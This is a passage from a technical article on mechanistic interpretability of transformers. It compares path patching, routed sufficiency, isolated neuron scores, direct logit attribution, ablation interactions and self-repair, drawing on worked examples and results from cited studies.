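Without the heads, the country's name wouldn't reach the last position, and the neurons there couldn't respond to it. Which heads are active depends on the task. The layer 9 head was active mainly on prompts about countries and inactive in the other tasks tested, whereas the layer 10 head was active in many tasks. The layer 9 head can also turn some countries into their capitals on its own, so the roles of the heads and the feed-forward layers overlap. The analysis treats each feed-forward layer as a unit and doesn't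 identify which neurons are responsible.

### Path patching

To find out which pathway carries an effect, researchers need to change one pathway and leave the others alone. Earlier researchers did this for paths from one attention head to the query, key or value inputs of other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of paths through a network.

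Their simplest illustration is a network with two components, $f_0$ followed by $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Path patching gives each occurrence its own label, so that each can take a different value:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

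Let $f_0$ be a neuron and $f_1$ a later head. The neuron's direct path starts at $x_1$, and its path through the head starts at $x_3$. If we replace only $x_3$ with a different input, the head receives the neuron's write from that input, while the output scores still receive the original write directly. Any change in the answer must therefore have come through the head.

The effects of separate paths may not add up to their joint effect. The paths from $x_2$ and $x_3$ meet inside $f_1$, and if $f_1$ is nonlinear, changing both inputs can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

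Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the method to test explanations of which paths matter. They feed the original input to the paths an explanation names and a different input to all the others, then measure how much the output changes. If the explanation is right, the output should barely change. They report the proportion explained, which is 100% if the output never changes and 0% if the explanation does no better than a baseline in which none of the paths under study matter.

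Their main test separates the query, key and value inputs of an attention head. A model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text tends to complete a later "N" with "athan". This behaviour is called induction. In the standard account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A later head uses the current token as its query, finds the position whose key carries the matching mark, and copies the token at that position as its value.

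In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, restricting the value input to the path proposed in a well-known account explained 64% of the later heads' effect. Restricting the query explained 49% and the key 53%, but all three restrictions together explained only 28%. Adding paths that the account had left out raised this to 73.5%. Some of these paths carried information about several recent tokens, and others supported a second behaviour of one of the heads, a general tendency to repeat earlier words.

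Which pathways an experiment detects depends on the input it substitutes for the original. On prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added random noise to the prompt and passed the result through head 6 of layer 5, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps detect the presence of a number. Swapping one number for another doesn't change that, so the head appears unimportant in the second test.

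A good score shows that the named paths are sufficient, but other paths may be too. If a majority vote among ten identical components determines the outcome, any six of them explain it perfectly. The result also applies only to the inputs tested. The largest model in the 2023 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

*The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most standard technique in the field. Researchers typically work backward from the output. They first look for heads with a strong direct effect on the scores, then for components that feed those heads, and so on towards the input.

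### Tracing a neuron through one head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to individual neurons to study how models choose between singular and plural verbs. The verb should be "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The information about grammatical number is at the second token, so at least one attention head has to carry it to the last token.

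They trace the behaviour through the training of pythia-1b, an open model, and of ten copies of the smaller pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. Pythia-1b has 16 layers, each with 8,192 neurons and 8 attention heads. They use 400 pairs of sentences to find components and 192 other pairs to test them. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors".

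Their basic quantity is the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb. For the finished pythia-1b it is 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. They then copy the activations of a component $C$ from one sentence of a pair (the source) into a run on the other (the base). Sufficiency measures how far this moves the model towards the source's verb:

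$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{\text{base}} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{source}}}{G^{\text{base}} - G^{\text{source}}}.$$

All three gaps compare the same two verbs, so $G^{\text{source}}$ is negative for a model that gets the source sentence right. At 0% the patch has no effect, and at 100% it has as much effect as replacing the whole sentence. A companion measure, necessity, is the share of the gap removed by replacing the component's activations with their averages.

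To find out how much of a neuron's effect passes through a particular head, Yao and colleagues patch the neuron twice. The first time, everything after it responds freely. The second time, they hold what the head takes from the neuron's position at its value from the base sentence. The effect lost the second time is the neuron's routed sufficiency through that head:

$$\text{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\, h \text{ blocked}).$$

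For instance, if patching a neuron has a sufficiency of 6%, and blocking the head lowers this to 1%, then 5 percentage points pass through the head.

For a neuron that comes after the head, they patch the head instead, then repeat the patch while restoring the neuron's original activation:

$$\text{RSuff}_{h \to n} = \text{Suff}(h) - \text{Suff}(h;\, n \text{ restored}).$$

The two formulas therefore separate downstream from upstream pathways. Blocking the head shows how much the head uses an earlier neuron's output, and restoring the neuron shows how much of the head's output a later neuron passes on.

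The block applies to the head's value input, which is the information the head copies. If a neuron changes where the head attends, the measure may not include that effect in the head's share. A second head may also carry some of the same information, so the shares for separate heads need not add up to the neuron's whole effect. Yao and colleagues partly account for this overlap by also blocking two heads at once when deciding whether a neuron is on either route.

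### The same behaviour through a different head

The models learned agreement early. Pythia-1b got 99.0% of the test pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. Between those two points, the number of neurons involved fell sharply and the main route moved to another head. The table below gives each head's score, which is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The last column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both measures.

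| Training step | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 2, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 | Subject neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The neurons changed much less than the route. All 21 subject neurons needed at step 18,000 were already needed at step 8,000, and 18 were still needed at the end.

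At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues then calculated routed sufficiency for the 32 neurons ranked highest by relevance patching, which estimates a neuron's contribution from gradients. They measured it across the subject, the preposition and the end of the prompt together. Early in training, the neurons on either route worked mainly through head 7 of layer 15. Around the middle of the transition, many neurons before layer 13 had mixed routes. By the end, most neurons on both sides worked with head 7 of layer 13.

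The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last. At most one feed-forward layer can act on the output of a head there, whereas more layers remain after layer 13 in which neurons can turn the subject's number into a choice of verb. Yao and colleagues do not claim this as the reason for the move, and they leave the cause open. The route also did not move to an earlier layer in every model. In pythia-410m, the leading head changed in six of the ten seeds: to an earlier layer in three, to a later one in two, and to another head in the same layer in one.

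The study shows that neurons can remain important for one behaviour while the attention head that carries their information changes. But it compares stages of training, and training also changed the neurons' own weights. In a finished model the weights are fixed, so a change of head between tasks would have to come from the inputs alone.

### A circuit of 18 neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a small circuit around head 7 of layer 13 in the fully trained pythia-1b. They started with 21 candidate neurons, some of them picked by hand, and dropped the three whose removal had the least effect. Of the remaining 18, ten act at the subject in layers 1 to 12, and eight act at the end of the prompt in layers 14 and 15.

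The ten subject neurons respond to plural nouns. One neuron in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and other kinds of words. The head carries the information from the subject to the last position. There, three of the eight later neurons favour the correct verb and five work against it. Replacing the activations of those five with their averages increased the agreement gap by 25%.

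Patching the whole circuit moved the model 83% of the way to the other verb. Patching a set about 6,000 times larger, made up of the same head and every neuron in the same layers and positions, moved it 88%. Patching the head alone moved it 68%. Within the head's 256-dimensional value output, a single direction accounted for essentially all of the head's effect, and patching the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. A subject neuron's write therefore has to change what the head carries in that direction to reach the answer by this route.

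The circuit doesn't include everything that contributes to agreement. Head 2 of layer 15 carries some of the information separately, and so do neurons at the preposition. At the end of training, the effect of head 7 of layer 13 through the preposition was about half its effect through the subject. The preposition is the same word in both sentences of a pair, so an earlier head must have brought the subject's number there. Part of the information therefore passes through two heads in turn. Yao and colleagues also left out the neurons of layer 0, because ablating them damaged the model's predictions too broadly. They suspect that these neurons construct the number information.

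The gradient estimate used to choose the candidates also ignored paths through later feed-forward layers, so it could undervalue a neuron that works mainly by activating other neurons. Including those paths left 42 of the top 50 neurons in place, but only 356 of the top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 either way. These results suggest that ignoring the paths mattered little for the strongest neurons but a good deal for the rest.

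Yao and colleagues also tested how well the circuit works when the task changes. They first replaced the six verb forms used as answers, such as "is" and "are", with 36 other verb pairs, which changes the answer direction. The agreement gap shrank from 3.48 to 2.19, but the circuit's sufficiency was 85%, almost the same as before. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns, which change the input to the subject neurons, and also 82% on 80 Wikipedia sentences, each paired with a hand-made version with the opposite grammatical number.

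Adding one adverb at the end, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut the circuit's sufficiency to 42%. The model still preferred the right verb by a wide gap of 3.70, so it must have relied more on components outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight later neurons may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase, and other neurons may take over after an adverb. They have not yet looked for those neurons.

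## What does a score miss when it ignores the pathways?

An isolated score rates a neuron without regard to the heads and neurons before and after it. Scoring every neuron this way takes only one forward pass per input, but the ranking can be badly wrong. The kind of error depends on which quantities go into the score.

### Scores based on activations alone

The crudest isolated scores are statistics of a neuron's activation over a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues use three of them as baselines for HONES. For each input $x$, they first take the neuron's highest activation at any token position, $m(x)$. Over $N$ inputs, the three statistics are:

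- Activation probability, $p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}[m(x) > 0]$, is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active somewhere.
- Mean activation, $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x |m(x)|$, is the average size of that highest activation.
- Activation entropy, $H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, is largest when the neuron is active on exactly half the inputs.

Suppose that neuron A's highest activations on four inputs are 2, 2, 0 and 0, while neuron B reaches 6 every time.

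| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 1 | 6 |
| Activation entropy | 0.69 | 0 |

B ranks first on two of the statistics and A on the third. None of the formulas uses the output vectors, so every number in the table would stay the same if A and B swapped them, even though each neuron would then write in a different direction. The numbers also wouldn't change if every later head stopped attending to the positions where A and B write.

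Taking the maximum over positions causes further problems. A neuron that is active at a single patch of an image counts as active for the whole input, even if no head carries what it writes to the last token. Longer inputs have more neurons that are active at some position, which pushes $p$ towards 1. The maximum also hides large negative activations, which are common in gated layers. If a neuron's activations at two positions are −5 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.1.

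Wang and colleagues tested the rankings on two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They suppressed the top 1% of neurons in each ranking and measured the relative drop in accuracy on questions about images. They also tested direct logit attribution.

| Ranking | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 11.33% | 5.00% |
| Mean activation | 6.82% | 22.05% |
| Activation entropy | 3.20% | −2.36% |
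| Direct logit attribution | 7.40% | 9.80% |
| Random neurons | 0.85% | 2.45% |

Most of the lists did better than chance, but none did well in both models. Suppressing the neurons with the highest entropy even made Qwen slightly more accurate. Direct logit attribution, which does use the output vector and the answer direction, was not clearly better than the activation statistics. The study's results for reading text in images are hard to use because the drops for all three activation statistics are identical in the two models, which looks like a copying error.

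Wang and colleagues give several reasons why a highly active neuron may be unimportant. It may respond to many unrelated things, it may work against the answer, or attention may filter out what it writes. The masking results are compatible with all of these explanations and don't show which ones apply.

There is some evidence from image classification that neurons and features can work against the answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) examines ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. In deeper layers, the activations contained more information about an image's class, but the most active features diverged from the components that caused the classification and came to work against it. The researchers grouped both activations and causal contributions with sparse autoencoders, which decompose a layer's activity into rarely active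 features. They then ablated the components belonging to the feature most correlated with each class. In the later feed-forward layers, ablations based on contributions caused more class-specific damage than those based on activations. The effects were weaker in these layers than in the full token vectors, which is where the researchers saw the most active features work against the classification.

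### Writes that later components remove

Direct logit attribution treats a write as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. If a later component adds the negative of the write, the neuron still gets full credit for it.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such a case in gelu-4l, a small language model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The write in question comes from an attention head, head 2 of layer 0. To find out how much of the head's output $b$ is still in the stream $r$ at a later point, one can compute

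$$\frac{r \cdot b}{b \cdot b},$$

which is about 1 while the output is still there and 0 once nothing is left along its direction. Over 300 passages from the training data, the typical value stayed close to 1 through layer 1 and fell to about 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction to $b$, and together they removed about 90% of it.

The researchers then subtracted $b$ from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads only, so every other component still received it. This stopped most of the removal, so the six heads were responding to the write rather than just adding a fixed vector that happened to point the other way.

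They also looked for prompts on which this makes attribution misleading. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top prediction is "State", and direct logit attribution attributes a sizeable share of that prediction to the layer 0 head. But when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, its score stayed about the same. The score therefore didn't depend on the word "Michigan", so the head can hardly have contributed to predicting "State". Feeding unrelated text to the four other heads with the highest attributions strongly changed their scores.

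The clean-up heads get the opposite error: a negative score for removing something that never counted toward the output. The researchers isolated the part of these heads' output that came from the early head's write. Across about 30,000 token positions, the attribution of that part had a correlation of −0.72 with the early head's attribution. For the clean-up heads' whole output, the correlation was only −0.16, perhaps because these heads also do much else. The two errors cancel when the contributions of all components are added, so one cannot tell from the total that the shares are wrong.

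If later components remove a fraction $c$ of a write, then $Pv = -cv$ in the approximation for the total effect, $\frac{a}{s}\,u_t \cdot (v + Pv)$. The total effect is then $1-c$ times the direct effect. If $c$ is 0.9, a write with an attribution of 1.0 changes the logit by only 0.1. But an erased write may still have been important, because another component may have read it before it was erased. Whatever that component wrote as a result also belongs to $Pv$.

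This is one head in one small model, and the researchers don't claim the behaviour is general. They recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious scores can cancel, and adding activation patching to capture indirect effects. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron's write. Gerstner and Schütze's depletion neurons, which subtract a direction they read, are obvious candidates for clean-up in feed-forward layers, but nobody in the work described here has measured how often they erase another neuron's write.

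### Writes that lose influence in the next step

A write can also lose influence while it remains in the stream. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) studied how feed-forward layers change the mixture of input tokens at each position. These layers read a vector that is already a mixture, and they can strengthen some tokens' contributions and weaken others.

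Kobayashi and colleagues estimated how strongly each input token contributed to the vector at each position, before and after every step in a layer. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of contributions. On average, the feed-forward network by itself changed the contributions by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Much of this change was gone once the network's output had been added to the residual stream and passed through the next normalisation.

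Kobayashi and colleagues found two causes. First, in most layers the stream vector was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output added to it, so the old mixture dominated the sum. Second, the normalisation multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. Feed-forward outputs had unusually large values in a few coordinates, and those coordinates tended to have small weights. When they left out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest weights, the change made by the feed-forward network shrank to 0.09 in BERT and to almost nothing, 0.02, in GPT-2.

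BERT normalises the stream itself, so later layers receive the write only in its scaled-down form. GPT-2 normalises a copy for the next attention layer and leaves the full-size write in the stream, where a later component with different weights can still use it. In either model, a score based on the length of the write would overrate a neuron if most of its write falls in coordinates that are scaled down for the components that read it.

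This evidence is less direct than the gelu-4l experiment. Both models are small, and the study measured the mixture of tokens, not the model's answer. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the cancellation as a sign of redundancy, but they didn't test whether the canceled changes would have affected any prediction.

### Writes with almost no direct effect

Isolated scores can also be too low. This happens with the last-layer neurons from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that lower a model's confidence by lengthening the final vector. The stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and these neurons write almost exclusively to about a dozen perpendicular directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks nearly to zero.

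One experiment on confidence neurons replaced a neuron's activation with its mean on 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded the average absolute change in the model's loss, once with the final normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held fixed. For 100 random last-layer neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed a great deal, and some of the six kept only a small fraction of their effect when the scale was fixed. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed, so it misses the part of a neuron's effect that comes from changing that scale.

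Suppose the correct token leads its only serious rival by 4 logits, or odds of about 55 to 1. If a neuron lengthens the final vector enough to raise $s$ by a quarter, the lead shrinks to 3.2 logits and the odds to about 25 to 1. The neuron's attribution for both tokens can still be zero. Because the top answer stays the same, even an ablation test would show no effect if it measured only accuracy.

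The effect of such a neuron depends on the text. The researchers gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and the model became very confident in the second half. One of the six neurons, 11.2378, counteracts this confidence. When they capped its activation in the second half at its average in the first half, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%.

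The neuron's activation depends on a pathway through induction heads, which detect repeated text. Forcing one of these heads, in layer 5, to attend only to the first token significantly reduced the activation. Also restricting two more induction heads in this way reduced it almost to its level in the first half of the text. An average over ordinary text would hide most of this effect, since long exact repeats are rare.

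Other neurons affect the whole vocabulary. Some last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M, for example, raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The projection of such a write onto one answer token mainly reflects how common that token is.

Components can also matter by changing what later components do. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The second question requires the model to set aside the image, and all five models often failed to do so. The researchers then used only images for which a model answered both questions correctly.

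Patching activations at the last token revealed a small group of heads that supports the answer from memory. Ablating the group switched 68% to 96% of these answers to the colour in the image, depending on the model. It changed at most 7.5% of the answers to the question about the image itself.

Lietzow and colleagues then took the difference between each head's outputs under the two questions, projected it onto the vocabulary, and checked whether the colour in the image was among the top 20 tokens. For a few late heads, it was among them in more than 80% of cases. Most of the other heads had hit rates near zero despite their strong causal effects, so a ranking by vocabulary projection would have missed them. In two of the three model families, the selected heads shifted their attention between image and text depending on the question. In the third, PaliGemma, they attended to the image under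 both questions but extracted different information from it.

The result concerns attention heads at the last position, and the flip rates come from ablating the whole group of heads at once. Lietzow and colleagues tested whole feed-forward layers, not individual neurons, and found weaker, less consistent effects. The result therefore shows that components can be important without writing answer tokens, but not how many feed-forward neurons are like this.

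### Neurons on many pathways

As part of their case for HONES, Wang and colleagues also argue that "neurons participating in multiple routing paths can receive inflated importance scores" when a method ignores attention heads. A neuron that many tasks use would then score high even for a task that barely needs it.

This is easy to believe for activation statistics. A neuron that detects something common, such as a person in a picture, will be active on most inputs whatever the question is, so it will have a high activation probability for every task, including those in which no later component uses what it writes. The argument is weaker for direct logit attribution, because its formula doesn't include the number of pathways. A neuron on many pathways gets a high score only if what it writes also points towards the answer.

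Wang and colleagues state the claim in their introduction but don't test it separately. If HONES finds more damaging sets of neurons than an isolated score does, the reason could be inflation, erasure, or any other error in the isolated score.

A direct test would need three numbers for each neuron: its isolated score for a task, the measured effect of ablating it on that task, and the number of pathways it takes part in across many tasks. One could count pathways by disturbing important heads one at a time and recording which ones change the neuron's activation. If taking part in more pathways inflates the isolated score, then among neurons with the same measured effect, those on more pathways should have higher isolated scores. The test would have to compare neurons with similar average activation, because a very active neuron may both score high and appear on many pathways. A head-conditioned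 score should be inflated less, or not at all.

The ablations would also have to cover other tasks, to separate a neuron that the target task needs from one whose removal damages everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) offers an example, using ablation to measure both the necessity and the specificity of the sets of components that language models use for particular tasks. Its main experiments set activations to zero. Because zero is an arbitrary value, it repeats them with average activations, and a test of inflation should do the same. Ablating neurons one at a time could also understate their importance where other neurons can take over.

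The closest existing data come from Wang and colleagues, who took the top 1% of neurons by HONES score for each of four tasks, grouped them by how many of the four lists they were on, and masked each group. In LLaVA, masking the neurons shared only by question answering and retrieval lowered question-answering accuracy by 10.7%, compared with 5.9% for the neurons on the question-answering list alone. In Qwen, the drops were 26.0% and 14.8%. So a high score can be accurate for a neuron that several tasks use.

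Masking the neurons on all four lists in LLaVA lowered question-answering accuracy by 1.4% and performance on reading text by only 0.2%, although each neuron was in the top 1% for both tasks. We would expect this pattern if HONES's own scores were inflated. But this group is much smaller than the task-specific ones, and masking a few neurons may do little damage even if each has a large effect for a single neuron. Comparing the drop per neuron with that for random groups of the same size would be more informative.

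### The total effects of A and B

In the running example, a later head that reads the second coordinate raises A's total effect from 1.0 to 2.0. B writes (1.2, 0, 6), which is zero in that coordinate, so the head doesn't change B's effect.

If we add a later neuron at the last position with input vector (0, 0, 1) and output vector (−0.15, 0, 0), it reads the 6 that B wrote in the third coordinate. Its activation is therefore 6, and it writes (−0.9, 0, 0), which reduces B's total effect from 1.2 to 0.3.

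| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 6 |
| Direct effect | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Through the later head | +1.0 | 0 |
| Through the later neuron | 0 | −0.9 |
| Total effect | 2.0 | 0.3 |

B ranks first by activation, by direct effect, and by the log-probability, length and alignment scores computed earlier. But A's total effect is more than six times as large as B's.

B's rank can easily change because most of its long write lies outside the answer direction, where even a component that reads it weakly can turn it into a sizeable effect. Suppose the task makes the head attend elsewhere, so that A's total effect is only 1.0. The later neuron would then need to subtract just over 0.033 times the third coordinate, instead of 0.15 times, to put B behind A. In a task where neither the head nor the later neuron reads these writes, the ranking by direct effect is correct.

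### When an isolated score is enough

No later layer uses what a last-layer neuron writes at the last position, so the neuron's direct effect there, measured by subtracting the write, is also its total effect. Direct logit attribution approximates this effect well as long as the write barely changes the scale of the final normalisation. Results for the 100 random neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* suggest that this holds for most last-layer neurons.

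The exceptions are fairly easy to find from the weights. The same researchers calculated what fraction of each output vector's length lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the neurons with the largest fractions were also those that worked most through the normalisation.

If a neuron is a layer or two before the last, a few later components can read its output. A score that ignores them is still adequate if they hardly respond to that output, which one can check by comparing the neuron's direct and total effects on a sample of inputs. The check is valid only for the task it was run on, since other components may respond to the neuron in another task. Direct attribution can't rank neurons by what they write at earlier tokens, because those writes have no direct effect on the prediction being scored.

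Isolated scores are also useful for choosing which neurons to test by patching or ablation. Those tests can show that a neuron like B has little effect despite its high score. But a neuron like A may score too low to be chosen, in which case the tests will miss it.

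## What does removing a neuron show, alone or in a group?

Ablation measures a neuron's total effect even if we don't know which pathways carry it. It would therefore rank neuron A above neuron B, unlike the isolated scores.

Ablation compares the intact model with a damaged one. If another component already does the same work, or takes over once the neuron is removed, ablation has little effect even when the neuron contributes a lot in the intact model.

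### Joint and single effects

Let $\Delta(S)$ be the amount by which the answer's logit falls when we ablate a set $S$ of neurons. The interaction between two neurons is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}).$$

Suppose a later component adds 2 to the answer's logit when neurons $i$ and $j$ are both active. The results of ablation depend on how that component uses the two neurons.

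| What the later component does | Remove $i$ | Remove $j$ | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 for each active neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 2 if at least one is active | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Adds 2 only if both are active | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

If a later component needs only one of two neurons, removing either one alone has no effect. If it needs both, removing either one loses the pair's whole contribution of 2, so the single effects add up to 4. Neurons A and B don't interact, because no later component reads both of their writes. With the normalisation factor fixed, removing both lowers the logit by 2.3, the sum of their total effects of 2.0 and 0.3.

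Larger groups can have interactions that no pair reveals. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard formula that extends the definition to sets of any size. For three neurons it gives

$$I(i,j,k) = \Delta(ijk) - \Delta(ij) - \Delta(ik) - \Delta(jk) + \Delta(i) + \Delta(j) + \Delta(k).$$

The joint effect of a group is then the sum of its neurons' single effects and all the interactions within the group. The number of terms doubles with each added neuron, so researchers can test every subset only when the group is small.

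### Neurons that can replace one another

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing these six neurons changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

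Damage here is the KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions, which is zero if the two are identical. On prompts ending in "an", setting the six neurons' activations to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99. Doing the same to six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. They first ablated the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers, except four that are important on a large share of all prompts. The table gives the average divergence for some subsets.

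| Members of the group that remain | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.65 |
| All except 14.11888, 5.3846 and 12.14182 | 2.20 |
| Only 14.11888 | 0.68 |
| Only 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 5.3846 and 12.14182 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

On its own, neuron 14.11888 removes most of the damage, far more than any of the other five. Yet taking it out of the full group changes almost nothing. If we tested the six neurons only by taking them out of the group one at a time, we would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations are enough to produce it.

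Part of the jump from 0.07 to 0.65 may come from using divergence as the measure. For small changes in the logits, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two neurons each shift the logits by the same small amount and their shifts add up, together they produce about four times the divergence of one. An interaction in the divergence therefore doesn't always mean that the neurons interact in their effect on the logits.

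Other groups are much less redundant. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing neuron 23.6134 alone raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So groups of similar size found by the same method can differ greatly in how much they depend on one neuron.

The figure of 7.37 may overstate the neuron's importance in the intact model, because almost all the other feed-forward neurons in the tested layers were already missing and could not make up for its removal.

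### Components that take over after a loss

In the "an" group, the remaining neurons may keep doing what they did before. In other cases, removing one component changes the behaviour of another. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described how later layers compensate for an ablated layer, which they called the Hydra effect. Researchers now usually call it self-repair.

A third neuron, C, shows how this can happen. It comes after A at the same position and activates only when the stream's second coordinate is low:

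$$a_C = \text{ReLU}(1.8 - x_2), \qquad v_C = (1, 0, 0).$$

A writes 2 into the second coordinate, so C is normally inactive. Without A, the coordinate is zero and C adds 1.8 to the answer's logit. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by only 0.2 instead of 2.0, and removing C alone has no effect. Removing both lowers it by 2.0, which gives an interaction of +1.8.

The best-documented backups are attention heads, not neurons. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the correct name's lead over the wrong one barely fell. The table gives only the attention heads' direct contributions to this lead, in logits.

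| | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Lead of the correct name | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight backups nearly tripled their contribution. When Gong and colleagues held them at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the summed effects of removing each one alone. The backups don't account for all of the compensation, because the other 133 heads together changed by about as much.

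Normalisation alone causes some apparent self-repair, because it can enlarge the rest of the stream after an ablation. To rule this out as the main cause, Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation's scale at its original value, and the known backups still kept about 80% of the growth in their effects.

Conditional co-ablation is Gong and colleagues' method for finding such backups. It needs a set $S$ of components already known to matter. For every other component $u$, it measures the effect of ablating $u$ before and after the removal of $S$:

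$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's logits, weighted by each token's original probability. With A as the known set, C would score high because its effect on the answer's logit grows from zero to 1.8. When components are measured one at a time in the intact model, C looks the same as a neuron that does nothing, because its activation is zero and stays zero after a small change in its input, and ablating it has no effect.

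For the eight known backups, the method ranked a backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them one at a time from the intact model did so 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gong and colleagues also tried removing 16 other sets of three heads that were at similar depth and did similar damage when removed. The method's figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

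The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score agreed with measured self-repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The formulas apply equally to neurons, but all of these results are for heads, so they don't show how often neurons act as dormant backups.

### Collapse when every member is gone

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report a much more extreme interaction. They ranked the units of 21 language models by how much noise in the input changed their activations, then set the highest-ranked units to zero until the model broke down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B broke down after losing three units. When asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with the first unit missing, 46% with two missing, and 0.0005% with all three missing.

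In two smaller models, they tested every subset of the four critical units. The table shows how poorly the models predict the next token in ordinary text, measured as perplexity.

| Units set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

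If the effects of masking each unit alone added up on the log-perplexity scale, masking all four units in the 1B model would raise its perplexity to about 19.6. The actual perplexity is about 80,000 times higher.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the units cooperate and that each depends on the others. The table fits redundancy better. If the units needed one another, removing any one of them should cause the collapse, but keeping any one of the four prevents it.

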